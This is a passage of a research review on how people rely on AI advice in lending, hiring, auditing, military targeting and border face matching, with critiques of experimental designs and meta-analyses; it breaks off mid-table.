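A lender can make good profits while refusing people because of their sex or nationality. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on this problem for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It had 1,411 participants in Germany and Italy, 705 working in banking and 706 in human resources, according to the team's conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

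Each professional chose 12 times between two applicants for a loan or a job. The applicants were real people who had earlier played a game about repaying money and taken an addition test, and the professionals' pay depended on how well an applicant they chose had done. About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality in its predictions. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The rest had a "fair" AI that ignored both characteristics. Gaudeul and colleagues told the professionals which AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

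The professionals followed both AIs equally often, and their review did not prevent the generic AI's discrimination. With the fair AI, their choices showed less gender bias but no less nationality bias. German and Italian participants tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality, and some overrode the fair AI to suit such preferences, reintroducing discrimination it had avoided.

Automation bias may not fully explain why participants followed the generic AI. It predicted applicants' performance more accurately than the fair one (about 92% against 85%), and participants earned more by choosing applicants who performed well. In follow-up interviews and workshops, they put their company's interests above their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also asked for better guidance on when to override. A bank gives staff conflicting instructions if it rewards them only for repayment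 but expects them to correct a biased model.

### Auditors who discount the AI

The clearest evidence of underreliance among finance professionals comes from auditing. Auditors judge estimates made by a company's managers, such as the value of rarely traded assets, and may ask a specialist in their own firm for a second opinion. In an experiment reported in *Man Versus Machine* (Commerford et al., 2022), auditors received evidence that contradicted the managers' estimate. They proposed smaller corrections when the evidence came from their firm's AI than when it came from a human specialist at the firm, especially when the managers had used relatively objective inputs.

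This is underreliance only if the AI's evidence deserved as much weight as the auditors gave the human specialist's. They may have trusted the specialist too much. But if the AI is right and the managers have overstated the value of their assets, a smaller correction leaves more of the error in the accounts investors read.

Later papers suggest that this discounting depends on the situation. Commerford and Holman (2022) argue in *Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists* that auditors probably use the source of evidence as a shortcut, particularly when they are not thinking hard about its content. *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, by Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, calls professionals' reluctance to rely on algorithms "highly contextually dependent". According to Gies College of Business (2025), a 2025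 study by Commerford and Ulla found that reliance also depends on how a firm describes its AI's ability to adapt. A firm might therefore increase its auditors' reliance on an AI by changing the description, whether or not that reliance is justified.

The argument that underreliance matters more in finance than in medicine fits these auditors and the German bank's customers, but not the suppliers who did better with more freedom to depart from the AI or the professionals who followed a discriminatory AI. The doctors in the GPT-4 trial also left much of the model's knowledge unused, so the contrast with medicine is not sharp either. Lenders need to know which overrides rest on real information. They could ask officers to write down the fact behind each override, and later compare how often those borrowers repaid with how often the others did.

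## How do military and security personnel rely on AI advice?

Armed forces already use AI decision support to choose targets. The US military's Maven Smart System identifies them using image recognition and other data, and US Central Command reportedly relied on it heavily in the war against Iran. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that 20 people using Maven performed about as well as a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 support staff in the 2003 Iraq war. Each of those 20 presumably has far more recommendations to check, and figures on speed and staffing do not show how many errors they catch. The published experiments test mostly civilians on much simpler tasks.

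### Friend or enemy?

One of the largest studies is the aeroplane experiment in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024). About 1,000 adults took part in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples represented the adult population, except in Russia and China, where they represented only city dwellers.

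In an experiment by Horowitz and Kahn, participants decided whether an aeroplane belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant judged ten aeroplanes, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and some identifying features hidden. In most rounds, a supposed AI or human analyst then gave advice, and participants could keep or change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and decided at random whether its advice was right.

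Horowitz and Kahn also scored participants on their knowledge of, familiarity with and experience using AI. People with the lowest combined scores changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with middle scores and 16% for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as aversion to AI among novices, overreliance among people with a little knowledge, and more balanced use among those with the most.

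These rates alone do not establish that, because they measure how often people changed their answers, not how often they were wrong. The most knowledgeable people changed their answers even less often than the supposedly averse novices. The advice was also right only half the time, which is no better than chance with two options. Participants had no way of knowing this, but they would have lost nothing on average by ignoring the advice.

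Another of Horowitz and Kahn's results is better evidence that knowledge of AI helps. When people who had done badly during practice switched between right and wrong answers, the share of switches from wrong to right rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their AI background increased. But few people were at the top of the scale, since only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

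### West Point cadets and the public

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to cadets training to be army officers at the US Military Academy at West Point. They invited all 529 cadets on a compulsory course, and 236 completed the task for a tiny amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the 2022 nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

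Kahn and colleagues measured errors only in the five easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in the practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer, as a share of easy AI rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer when its advice was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| "Algorithm aversion", as a share of easy AI rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

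The figures in the second row are about half those in the third, apparently because the second row includes rounds in which the AI was right. On either measure, wrong advice misled cadets less than half as often as it misled the public.

The 8.3% leaves out cadets who had already made the same mistake as the AI and so had no reason to switch. It therefore does not mean that cadets caught the other 92% of the AI's errors. If the cadets' first answers were as accurate as in practice, the AI's wrong advice would have matched their own mistake 23% of the time, and they would have ended up with the right answer in about 69% of the rounds where the AI was wrong.

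Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets were no less prone to algorithm aversion than the public. They conclude that reducing automation bias does not automatically reduce algorithm aversion, and that the two may need different remedies. Their conclusion is plausible, since someone who learns to doubt all advice will also reject more good advice, but the experiment is weak evidence for it because of how they measured aversion.

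Kahn and colleagues counted advice as followed only if the participant switched to it. Someone who was right from the start, received correct advice and kept her answer therefore appears to count as averse to AI. Suppose the advice is right in half the rounds and two groups accept every correction. A group whose first answers are right 77% of the time would score 38.5% for aversion, and a group whose first answers are right 52% of the time would score 26%. Both would score 50% if they never changed an answer. Similar scores from groups with such different skill do not show that the groups were equally averse. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

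The overall switching rates are less clear, because the text gives 6.5% for cadets and 11.6% for the public, while the summary tables give 14% and 23%. In both sets of figures, cadets switched little more than half as often as the public. Cadets also switched more often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5%) than when it was described as still in testing (4.6%), while the public made almost no distinction. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as a sign that cadets' trust is better calibrated. However, the "tested" adviser in the experiment was no more accurate, so the cadets were responding to a label. Relying on such labels is sensible only if the military can believe vendors' claims about testing.

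### What cadets can show about commanders

The comparison shows that results from the general public may not apply to people with military training, but it can't establish that the training made the difference. The cadets were much better at the task, and all were at an American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries and took part three years earlier. The gap in following wrong advice remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, sex, age and AI background. But five practice rounds measure skill only roughly, and the cadets may have tried harder. AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice, which gives little support to the idea that cadets' better knowledge of AI protected them. However, the analysis tested only for a straight-line relation, so it could have missed a rise and fall like the one in the larger survey.

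West Point graduates are more likely than most people to become senior army leaders, so the cadets are a reasonable sample of future junior officers. But they were about 22 years old and judged single aeroplanes with no consequences for a mistake. A commander may have decades of experience, a staff that filters the AI's output, and a history of using that system. Experience could help her spot errors, or a long record of correct advice could make her less inclined to look for them. Kahn and colleagues propose repeating the experiment with non-commissioned officers and with mid-career and senior officers.

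They also point out that an organisation's rules can cause overreliance. If standing procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, an officer who scored well in this experiment might still approve its mistakes.

### Real and synthetic faces

Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, tested 295 people recruited online. One of the researchers was from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, and the Ministry of Defence's ethics committee approved the study, but neither the task nor the participants were military. Participants viewed 80 faces, half of them photographs and half computer-generated, and decided which were real. Each face came with guidance described as coming from either an AI or other people, and the guidance was wrong half the time.

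Participants agreed with correct guidance for 76% of faces and with wrong guidance for 43%. Pearson and colleagues infer that people can follow guidance when it is right and disregard it when it is wrong, but answers would show this pattern to some extent even if people ignored the guidance. In an earlier study used as the baseline, unaided participants were right about 67% of the time, so their answers would have matched correct guidance 67% of the time and wrong guidance 33%. Agreement was higher than these baseline figures by about 9 points with correct guidance and about 10 with wrong guidance, so the guidance seems to have influenced people about equally whether it was right or wrong. Their overall accuracy (66%) was no better than the baseline.

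In the experiment by Pearson and colleagues, the supposed source of the guidance made no significant difference. *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (2020) similarly found that when two faces were labelled "same" or "different", the label shifted people's certainty equally whether it came from a computer or a person. However, among people given AI guidance in the Pearson experiment, those with a more favourable attitude to AI were worse at telling real faces from synthetic ones. The study found no such effect among those given human guidance.

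The participants also described their own reliance inaccurately. Those who said they had always used the guidance agreed with it for only 62% of faces. An armed force that asked its analysts how much they rely on an AI could also get misleading answers. Pearson and colleagues caution that people may behave differently in critical military reconnaissance than in an undemanding online task.

### Identity checks at the border

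Face matching is closer to a real security job. A border officer decides whether a traveller is the person in a passport photograph, often with help from automated face recognition. The average person gets 10% to 30% of face comparisons wrong when the faces are unfamiliar, according to *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (2024).

Professional experience does not reliably make people better at matching faces. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) cites one study in which passport officers did no better than untrained people, and another in which German officers did better than novices but those with longer service tended to do worse. Trained specialists known as facial examiners are consistently better.

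Impostors are also rare, which makes them harder to catch. Mueller and colleagues describe an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger in which people missed about 25% of mismatched face pairs when half of all pairs were mismatched, but nearly 50% when only 10% were. Most experiments on face recognition software use equal numbers of matches and mismatches, so they may underestimate how many impostors would get past an officer.

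Mueller and colleagues therefore used mismatched faces in only 10% of their pairs, along with a real face recognition system that got every pair right. They told participants that the system had been over 99.9% accurate on similar pairs. No participant did as well as the system. Because it made no errors, the experiment could measure only how often people rejected correct advice, not whether they would have caught a mistake.

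Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, did include system errors. They showed 129 Americans, recruited online, 78 pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds each. Participants first answered alone, then saw a simulated system's decision and answered again. The system was right for 72 pairs (92.3%), and participants knew its accuracy.

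The system's help improved accuracy most when people had the least time, but when its advice was wrong, it lowered accuracy under all three time limits. People with the system were on average less accurate than the system alone. At the system's error rate, a reviewer can match its accuracy only if the share of its errors she catches is at least 12 times the share of its correct outputs she overturns, and the average participant evidently did not reach that ratio.

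People might need more help matching faces when they are rushed. In *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2017), participants working without automated help became less accurate when they had under 4 seconds per pair of faces. They also became less accurate as the session went on, regardless of the time limit.

The experiment by Hua and colleagues set harder conditions than officers face at a border post. The faces disappeared before participants answered, so they could not look again after seeing the system's decision, whereas an officer can. Reported target times at passport control are 40 to 70 seconds per passenger, although officers also do other tasks in that time. Each participant saw only two system errors under each time limit. An earlier experiment by the same team, with an easier set of faces, showed the same pattern, but the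 effect was not statistically significant.

How much an officer can help also depends on the kind of error the system makes. When it wrongly rejects a genuine traveller because of a poor photograph, an injury or a face mask, an officer can often see why. The system may also accept an impostor, most likely one who closely resembles the passport holder. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (2022) argues that such false matches are rare in systems configured for security but much harder for people to detect than false rejections. In experiments by Carragher and Hancock, also cited by Mueller and colleagues, people made more errors on the pairs of faces that were difficult for the software, which suggests that people and software share weaknesses. An officer may therefore be quite good at helping honest travellers whom the system has rejected, but much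 less useful for catching impostors whom it has accepted.

### Patriot and Aegis

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares two American air-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. Both can automatically identify and fire at aircraft and missiles under human supervision.

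During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the Patriot missile system misidentified coalition aircraft in two incidents that killed three people. Army guidance made automatic engagement the default, and critics said the training relied on rote drills rather than judgement. In some of the incidents, the system was in a semi-automatic mode that left the final decision to the operator, who relied too heavily on the system and confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified aircraft.

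The US Navy favoured human judgement. Several sailors took part in identifying an aircraft, and a 1991 training manual warned that the equipment for telling friend from foe might malfunction. But in 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported a descending military aircraft. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and intelligence had warned of an attack.

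Even in this case, it is uncertain what the crew did with the advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin write that the crew rejected the system's output, which would be underreliance. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write that the crew did not seem to recognise the information. If the second account is right, a clearer display might have helped more than greater trust in the system.

The Army's operators trusted the machine too much and the Navy's trusted it too little, which fits the idea that an organisation's rules shape its errors. But in *Machine Failing* (2024), Jeffrey Ding traces the same accidents to decisions by senior procurement officials and contractors during software development. He argues that a better organisational culture in the Army could not have prevented Patriot's computer malfunction, which he attributes to poor contact between its users and the software's developers. Human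 error, procedures and software may all have contributed, and two accidents are too few to separate their effects.

Case histories also cannot show how often operators fail, because investigators study the errors that killed people, and an error that an operator catches may leave no public record. The same two Patriot incidents would have occurred whether the system misidentified friendly aircraft twice and operators missed both errors, or did so 100 times and operators caught 98. The armed forces could estimate how often operators catch such errors by running exercises with simulated aircraft and misidentifying some of them.

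### What a security review counted

In the systematic review *State-of-the-Art in Human-Centric Studies of AI-Enhanced Situational Awareness*, Salmela, Okkonen and Heikkiniemi (2025) looked for studies of AI systems that help security personnel understand what is happening around them. They found 724 records and examined 135 more closely. They rejected 95 of these because the studies assessed the AI's performance but not how people worked with it.

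Salmela and colleagues counted words in the 39 remaining articles. "Sensor" appeared 170 times in the articles from 2017 to 2020 and 407 times in those from 2021 to 2024, while "prediction" became less common. The counts show what researchers write about, but the review did not measure how often people followed AI advice, whether the advice was right, or whether AI improved their decisions. Romeo and Conti's review covered reliance, but few of its studies concerned national security. Armed forces may have better data that they keep secret.

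## What are the weaknesses of the experiments behind the reviews?

A reviewer at work usually knows the field, handles real cases and uses the same AI for months or years. Most experiments give people a few dozen cases in one sitting, and nobody is harmed if they get one wrong. Some of these differences make human review look worse than it is, and others make it look better.

### Participants and tasks

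The experiments often test laypeople instead of professionals. *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* (Gomez and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 105 articles on AI-assisted decisions published between 2013 and June 2023. Researchers tested 60 of the 108 tasks in these articles on non-experts. Lai and colleagues had already noted in their 2021 survey that most studies were about fields such as medicine and criminal justice but seldom recruited experts from them.

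Experiments on lay people probably overstate how often professionals accept wrong advice. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than novices did, and West Point cadets resisted them better than the public did. Experiments on lay people may also understate how much AI helps. In AutoAnalysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that crowdworkers benefited less from generative AI than other participants did (p < 0.001). That result is exploratory, and the crowdworkers may have had different tasks or tried less hard.

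Researchers often choose a task because a dataset for it exists. According to Lai and colleagues, this is why so many experiments ask people to predict whether a defendant will reoffend and so few are about hiring. Researchers also invent tasks, such as predicting which food an alien would like. This gives them more control, but the results may not apply to real decisions.

The choice of task can largely determine the result. Lai and colleagues distinguish tasks where AI imitates something people do well, such as recognising objects in photographs, from tasks where it finds patterns that people miss. For example, people do little better than guessing when they try to spot deceptive texts unaided. Most of the studies in the survey used the second kind of task, at which AI is often better than people. When it is, letting a person make the final decision tends to make the results worse. The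 average loss in the meta-analyses may therefore partly reflect which datasets were available. But institutions also tend to buy AI for work that it does better than their staff, so the selection of tasks is somewhat realistic.

An experiment that simplifies the task by withholding information available on the job will understate how many of the AI's errors a reviewer can catch. In a typical reoffending experiment, the participant sees only a short profile of the defendant. But the child-welfare workers in Allegheny County had heard the call and could open the family's records, and they made up for many wrong scores.

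### Low stakes

*Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026) tested whether people catch more of an AI's errors when more depends on their decisions. Its 52 participants, recruited online, diagnosed an invented bone disease in pictures of computer-generated creatures. They judged 40 pictures alone, then judged them again with an AI that was wrong about 12 of them. One group read that the disease was mild and that they would lose some of a £1.50 bonus if their accuracy fell below 75%. The others read that it was life-threatening and that they would lose some of a £4.50 bonus if their accuracy fell below 90%.

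With AI support, the high-stakes group took longer over each diagnosis but was no more accurate, and it accepted wrong advice more often. If this is true in general, low-stakes experiments understate overreliance. But the evidence is weak. Both groups' median rating of the task's importance was the highest possible, so the instructions may not have changed how much participants felt was at stake. When Johnson looked only at cases where participants had been right at first and the AI wrong, the high-stakes group kept the right answer less often (a median of 33% against 42%), but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.054). Participants also risked losing only a few pounds, which is very different from risking harm to a patient.

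### Frequent and simulated errors

The AI was wrong in 30% of cases in both Johnson's experiment and the mammogram study. Researchers use such high error rates because a participant who judges 40 cases would see fewer than one error on average if the AI were wrong in only 2% of them.

The AI's high error rates in these experiments probably make human reviewers look more useful than they would be at work. When the AI is wrong in 30% of cases, a reviewer reduces errors only if the share of wrong outputs she corrects is more than 2.3 times the share of correct outputs she wrongly overrides. When the AI is wrong in 2% of cases, the ratio must be more than 49. Rare errors can also be harder to notice, as in face matching. People may override fewer correct outputs when an AI is reliable, but they would have to override very few to offset these effects.

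The AI was simulated in 39 of the 105 articles that Gomez and colleagues reviewed. Lai and colleagues point out that simulation lets researchers set the AI's accuracy and the type of errors it makes, but that unrealistic behaviour can make the results invalid. Simulated errors could make people seem better or worse at catching the AI's mistakes than they would be with a real system. An invented error may be easier to spot because it is cruder than a real one, or harder to spot because it lacks the warning signs of a real failure, such as a blurred image.

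To get frequent errors without inventing them, Johnson trained a real image model and tested it on creatures in more varied positions than those it had learned from. It was right 69% of the time on these, compared with about 90% on pictures like those in its training. AutoAnalysis excludes simulated AI altogether, which avoids the problem but also leaves out experiments that used simulation to control the AI's errors.

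### Missing AI-alone arms

Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes in AutoAnalysis (about 9%) come with a measure of how the AI performed alone. The others cannot show whether people improved on the AI, so they may make human review look better than it is.

The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues left out experiments that hadn't tested the AI alone, and they warn that the experiments that had may differ systematically from the rest. For example, researchers might be more likely to report an AI's own score when it is impressive, which would make synergy look rarer than it is.

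The gap is often easy to fill. Wang and Baiocchi point out that an AI can record its recommendation even when the reviewer doesn't see it. Researchers can then score those recommendations wherever they know the right answer. The gap is harder to fill for a chatbot, because its answer depends on what the person asks.

### Few forms of interaction

Gomez and colleagues also recorded how people and AI worked together. They found 131 different sequences of steps in the 105 articles, and some sequences fit more than one row of this table.

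| What happens | Number of sequences |
|---|---|
| The AI's answer appears together with the case | 67 |
| The person answers first, then sees the AI's answer | 28 |
| The person has to request the AI's answer or more information | 25 |
| The AI gives related information, such as a risk level, but no answer to the decision itself | 16 |
| The person can adjust or correct what the AI does | 9 |
| The person or the AI can hand the decision to the other | 9 |
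| The AI asks the person for information step by step | 6 |

In about half of the sequences, people saw the AI's answer immediately, which makes anchoring more likely. These experiments may understate how many errors people could catch if they saw the answer later, although many workplaces also show it immediately. In only three cases could people choose whether to ask for the AI's answer. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about doctors who consult an AI only when they are unsure.

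Most of the studies involved one person and one AI, and most ended once the person had decided, so participants did not see the full consequences of their choices. The literature search ended in June 2023, before most of the experiments with large language models, so conversation with the AI is probably more common in newer studies.

### How repeated use changes the result

People may use an AI differently on the hundredth case than on the first. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomized trials of decision support, published from January 2023 to June 2026, in which some participants used the AI more than once. Only 51 (18.6%) examined whether the AI's effect changed with use or lingered after researchers took it away. The median number of decisions per person was 28, which many case reviewers would get through in a day. An AI tool extracted this information from the papers and Wang checked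 it, changing 36 of the entries on repeated use, so the 18.6% depends partly on one person's judgement.

Wang and Baiocchi define four effects, each of which compares the results of two groups of reviewers at the same point, such as their 100th case:

- The **immediate effect** compares reviewers who are getting the AI for the first time with reviewers who have never had it.
- The **habituation effect** compares reviewers who have had the AI on every case so far with reviewers who are getting it for the first time.
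- The **global effect** compares reviewers who have had the AI on every case with reviewers who have never had it.
- The **skilling effect** compares reviewers who have had the AI on every earlier case but lose it on this one with reviewers who have never had it. A negative effect means deskilling.

Let N be the accuracy of reviewers who have never had the AI, F that of reviewers getting it for the first time, and A that of reviewers who have always had it. The global effect is then the sum of the immediate and habituation effects:

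$$A - N = (F - N) + (A - F)$$

Suppose reviewers get 75% of cases right if they have never had the AI, 81% when they first get it, and 73% if they have had it all along. The immediate effect is a gain of 6 points, the habituation effect a loss of 8, and the global effect a loss of 2. A study that measured only first exposures would show a 6-point gain from a system that makes decisions slightly worse in regular use.

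Reviewers could have lost those 8 points because they came to accept the AI's advice too readily or because they learned to ignore it. Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviewing them to find out which. Researchers could also separate the cases where the AI was wrong from those where it was right. The reviewers' catch rate will have fallen if they have become too trusting, and their false-override rate will have risen if they have begun to ignore the AI.

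### Why randomizing case by case gives the wrong answer

In 52 of the 274 trials, researchers decided at random for each case whether the reviewer would have the AI. A reviewer who has it for half of the cases gets only half the exposure she would get at work, although the comparison seems fair because the same person works with and without it.

If habituation grows in proportion to exposure, it will lower the accuracy of the reviewers in the example by 4 points instead of 8. They will be 77% accurate with the AI and 75% without it, so the trial will show a gain of 2 points when the true effect of regular use is a loss of 2. If using the AI has also weakened their unaided judgement, say to 72%, the apparent gain will be 5 points.

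The direction of the error depends on how people's behaviour changes. Wang and Baiocchi calculated the direction for three simple patterns, assuming that the AI is right more than half the time and that there is no skilling effect. If reviewers develop alert fatigue, a trial randomized case by case overstates the benefit of the AI. If they learn when to trust the AI, the trial understates its benefit.

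The trial also understates the benefit if they develop automation bias, which is less intuitive. In this model, reviewers accept more of the AI's outputs whether they are right or wrong, and since most are right, their accuracy improves. In a long trial, the error in the estimated benefit approaches

$$-(1-p)(2\mu - 1)\beta$$

where p is the share of cases with the AI, μ is the AI's accuracy, and β is how much constant use raises the chance that a reviewer accepts its output. If p is 50%, μ is 90% and β is 20 percentage points, the trial understates the gain in accuracy by 8 points. But it also overstates the catch rate. In regular use, the catch rate would fall by 20 points as reviewers become more accepting, whereas in the trial it falls by only 10. The trial therefore makes the AI look less helpful than it is and the reviewer look like a better check than she is.

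The problem could affect some of the best field evidence. In the Dane County trial, which randomized case by case, Imai and colleagues found no sign that one case affected the next, but said their test may have been too weak to detect such an effect. The Swedish breast-screening trial assigned women at random, so it could have the same problem if the same radiologists read the images of both groups.

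### The stepped double wedge

Wang and Baiocchi propose measuring all four effects by randomizing the reviewers instead of the cases, with some starting or stopping partway through. They call this a stepped double wedge design. This table shows four of the groups in a trial with four decisions per person.

| Group | Decision 1 | Decision 2 | Decision 3 | Decision 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | AI | AI | AI | AI |
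| Never | No AI | No AI | No AI | No AI |
| Starts at 3 | No AI | No AI | AI | AI |
| Stops at 3 | AI | AI | No AI | No AI |

At decision 3, the immediate effect is "Starts at 3" minus "Never", and the habituation effect is "Always" minus "Starts at 3". The global effect is "Always" minus "Never", and the skilling effect is "Stops at 3" minus "Never". Other groups start or stop at decisions 2 and 4, so researchers can see how the effects change.

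The new design's main drawback is that it needs many participants. A trial with 28 decisions per person would have 56 groups, while the median trial in the review had only 89 participants. Splitting so few people into that many groups would make the estimates very imprecise. In simulations where automation bias grew, the new design estimated the global effect more accurately than case-by-case randomization only with more than about 175 reviewers if habituation was strong, or more than about 3,700 if it was weak.

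A simpler trial, in which some reviewers always have the AI and others never do, also avoids the bias in the global effect and needs fewer people. But it can't show how much of that effect comes from habituation or whether reviewers have lost skill. Whichever design they use, researchers who stop after 28 decisions will not learn what happens after a year. Reviewers in the same hospital may also influence one another's opinion of the AI, so researchers might have to randomize whole departments or hospitals.

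### Can an experiment show that people are biased?

*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) explains why researchers cannot call people's decisions biased if the experiment gave them too little information to identify the best one. A person who takes an umbrella because the forecast says rain is likely has not made a mistake just because it stays dry. Researchers should judge participants' decisions by what the participants knew, and tell them how their decisions will be scored.

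If researchers tell participants only how accurate an AI is, participants may not be able to work out whether to accept its advice. Suppose an AI flags 80% of fraudulent benefit claims and wrongly flags 20% of honest ones, which makes it 80% accurate however many claims are fraudulent. If half of the claims are fraudulent, a flag is right 80% of the time, and a participant who cares only about accuracy should accept it. If only one claim in ten is fraudulent, a flag is right about 31% of the time, and she should reject it unless the file contains other evidence of fraud.

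Hullman and colleagues checked 46 studies from the survey by Lai and colleagues. Researchers could score participants' decisions in 39 of these, and all 39 drew conclusions about flaws in those decisions. Only 10 of the 39 (26%) gave participants enough information to identify the best decision in at least one version of the experiment. A common problem was that researchers told participants how accurate the AI had been on test data, then showed them cases on which its accuracy was different. A participant who is told that an AI is 90% accurate and follows it is behaving sensibly, even if the AI is wrong on 30% of the cases the researchers chose.

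Johnson's experiment does better than most by this standard. Participants knew the possible diagnoses, the symptoms that defined the disease and the rule for the bonus. They practised on 20 pictures with the AI's suggestions and the correct answers. The AI was right 70% of the time in both the practice and the main task. Someone who could see every symptom clearly could have diagnosed the creatures without the AI.

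The bonus is a weaker point. Hullman and colleagues recommend using the same scoring rule to pay participants and to analyse their decisions, but Johnson counted wrong diagnoses, while the bonus depended on reaching an overall target that differed between the groups. A participant who followed the AI every time would have been 70% accurate. She could have expected to keep about two thirds of the bonus in the low-stakes group, if it fell evenly with accuracy, and none of it in the high-stakes group. The best strategy may therefore have differed between the groups, but this does not easily explain the result, because the high-stakes group had more reason to look for the AI's errors and yet accepted more of them.

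Hullman and colleagues answer several objections to their argument. One is that participants can fill the gaps with their own knowledge, such as which flights tend to be late. Hullman and colleagues reply that researchers would then also be grading participants on whether their beliefs happen to match the dataset. They suggest recording each person's own prediction first, then judging how well that person chooses between it and the AI's. Another objection is that real people are not perfectly rational. Their reply is that they use the rational decision only as a benchmark and do not expect people to reach it.

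A further objection is that explaining everything would make an experiment less realistic, since real decisions are just as vague. Hullman and colleagues reply that people at work have their own goals and beliefs, which a vague experiment does not reproduce. Its participants would each guess what the researchers wanted, so their answers would not be comparable.

A catch rate, the share of an AI's errors that reviewers catch, is still valid despite this criticism. If reviewers accept 60% of the errors, those errors remain whether or not the reviewers were biased. Hullman and colleagues agree that a randomized experiment can still show that an AI changed people's decisions, even if the participants lacked full information. The criticism matters more when an institution looks for a remedy. For example, a caseworker might accept wrong fraud flags because nobody has told her how rare fraud is.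 She needs that figure more than a warning about automation bias.

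## How trustworthy are the reviews themselves?

A review of sound experiments can still be misleading, because reviewers decide what to search for, which studies to include and how to combine them. The table compares the two meta-analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues, the automation bias review by Romeo and Conti, and *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems* by Jacomuzzi, Alioto and Magni (2026), which maps the discussion of cognitive bias in people who work with AI across ten other reviews.

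| | Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) | AutoAnalysis (2026) | Romeo and Conti | Jacomuzzi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication dates covered | January 2020 to June 2023 | Up to October 2026 | January 2015 to April 2025 | 2015 to September 2025 |
| Records found | 5,126 | 15,495 | 31 in PubMed, 17 in Google Scholar, 1 in Scopus | 49 |
| Included | 74 papers, 106 experiments | 420 papers, 451 experiments | 35 studies | 10 reviews |
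| Type of AI | Any, mostly not generative | Generative only | Any | Any |
| Designs admitted | Experiments that measured people alone, the AI alone and both together | Peer-reviewed experiments that measured people alone and with AI | Quantitative experiments in peer-reviewed journals | Reviews of any kind |
| Rating of study quality | None | None | None | None |

In their 2024 paper, Vaccaro and colleagues relied on peer review instead of rating each study, and they acknowledged that the studies may still vary in rigour.

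### How inclusion rules shape the answer

Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) could calculate synergy only for experiments that also tested the AI alone, so they left out research from real workplaces, such as the Swedish breast-screening trial. They also left out tasks that neither a person nor an AI can do alone.

AutoAnalysis excludes simple predictive models, rule-based aids and simulated systems, so its averages don't cover pretrial risk scores, the Polish algorithm for job seekers or the mammogram experiment with planted errors.

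The search was also more likely to reach the fields it started from, because the AI agents followed citations to and from the papers they had already admitted. Vaccaro and colleagues began by searching two databases and adding the studies from twelve earlier reviews. Four of those reviews were about education, and the rest covered programming, creativity, medicine and work in general. None was specifically about finance, security or public administration.

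Both meta-analyses count faster work as better performance. A caseworker who finishes in half the time because she has stopped checking the AI's output would improve on this measure, even though she no longer catches any of the AI's errors.

Romeo and Conti exclude conference proceedings, where computer scientists publish much of their research on AI advice. They therefore left out Bansal and colleagues' experiment using law-school admission questions, which the 2024 meta-analysis includes. But they included Buçinca's experiment on cognitive forcing, because the publisher issues papers from that conference as a journal.

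The review's search terms included "automation bias", "over-reliance" and "cognitive bias", but not "algorithm aversion" or "underreliance". The search was therefore more likely to find studies of doctors who followed bad advice than studies of doctors who ignored good advice. Most of the 35 studies report overreliance, but this does not show that overreliance is more common than underreliance.

### What an average can predict

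In the 2024 data, I² was 97.7% for synergy, so almost all the variation between results reflected real differences rather than chance. About three quarters of that real variation was between experiments, and the rest was between conditions or measures within the same experiment.

AutoAnalysis reports a lower I² for synergy, 93.8%, but its results do not necessarily agree more closely, because I² also depends on how large the studies are. In the 2024 analysis, the real variance between results was 1.19, and the sampling variance of a typical study was about 0.03, judging by the published I². If the studies had been smaller, with a sampling variance of 0.08, the same real variance would have produced an I² of 93.7%.

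For a single hospital or agency, a prediction interval is more useful than the average. The 2024 paper gives no prediction intervals, but one can calculate them from figures in its supplement:

$$g \pm t\sqrt{\tau^2 + SE^2}$$

Here τ² is the real variance between results, SE is the standard error of the average, and t is about 2.

| People with AI, compared with | Average g | 95% prediction interval (calculated) |
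|---|---|---|
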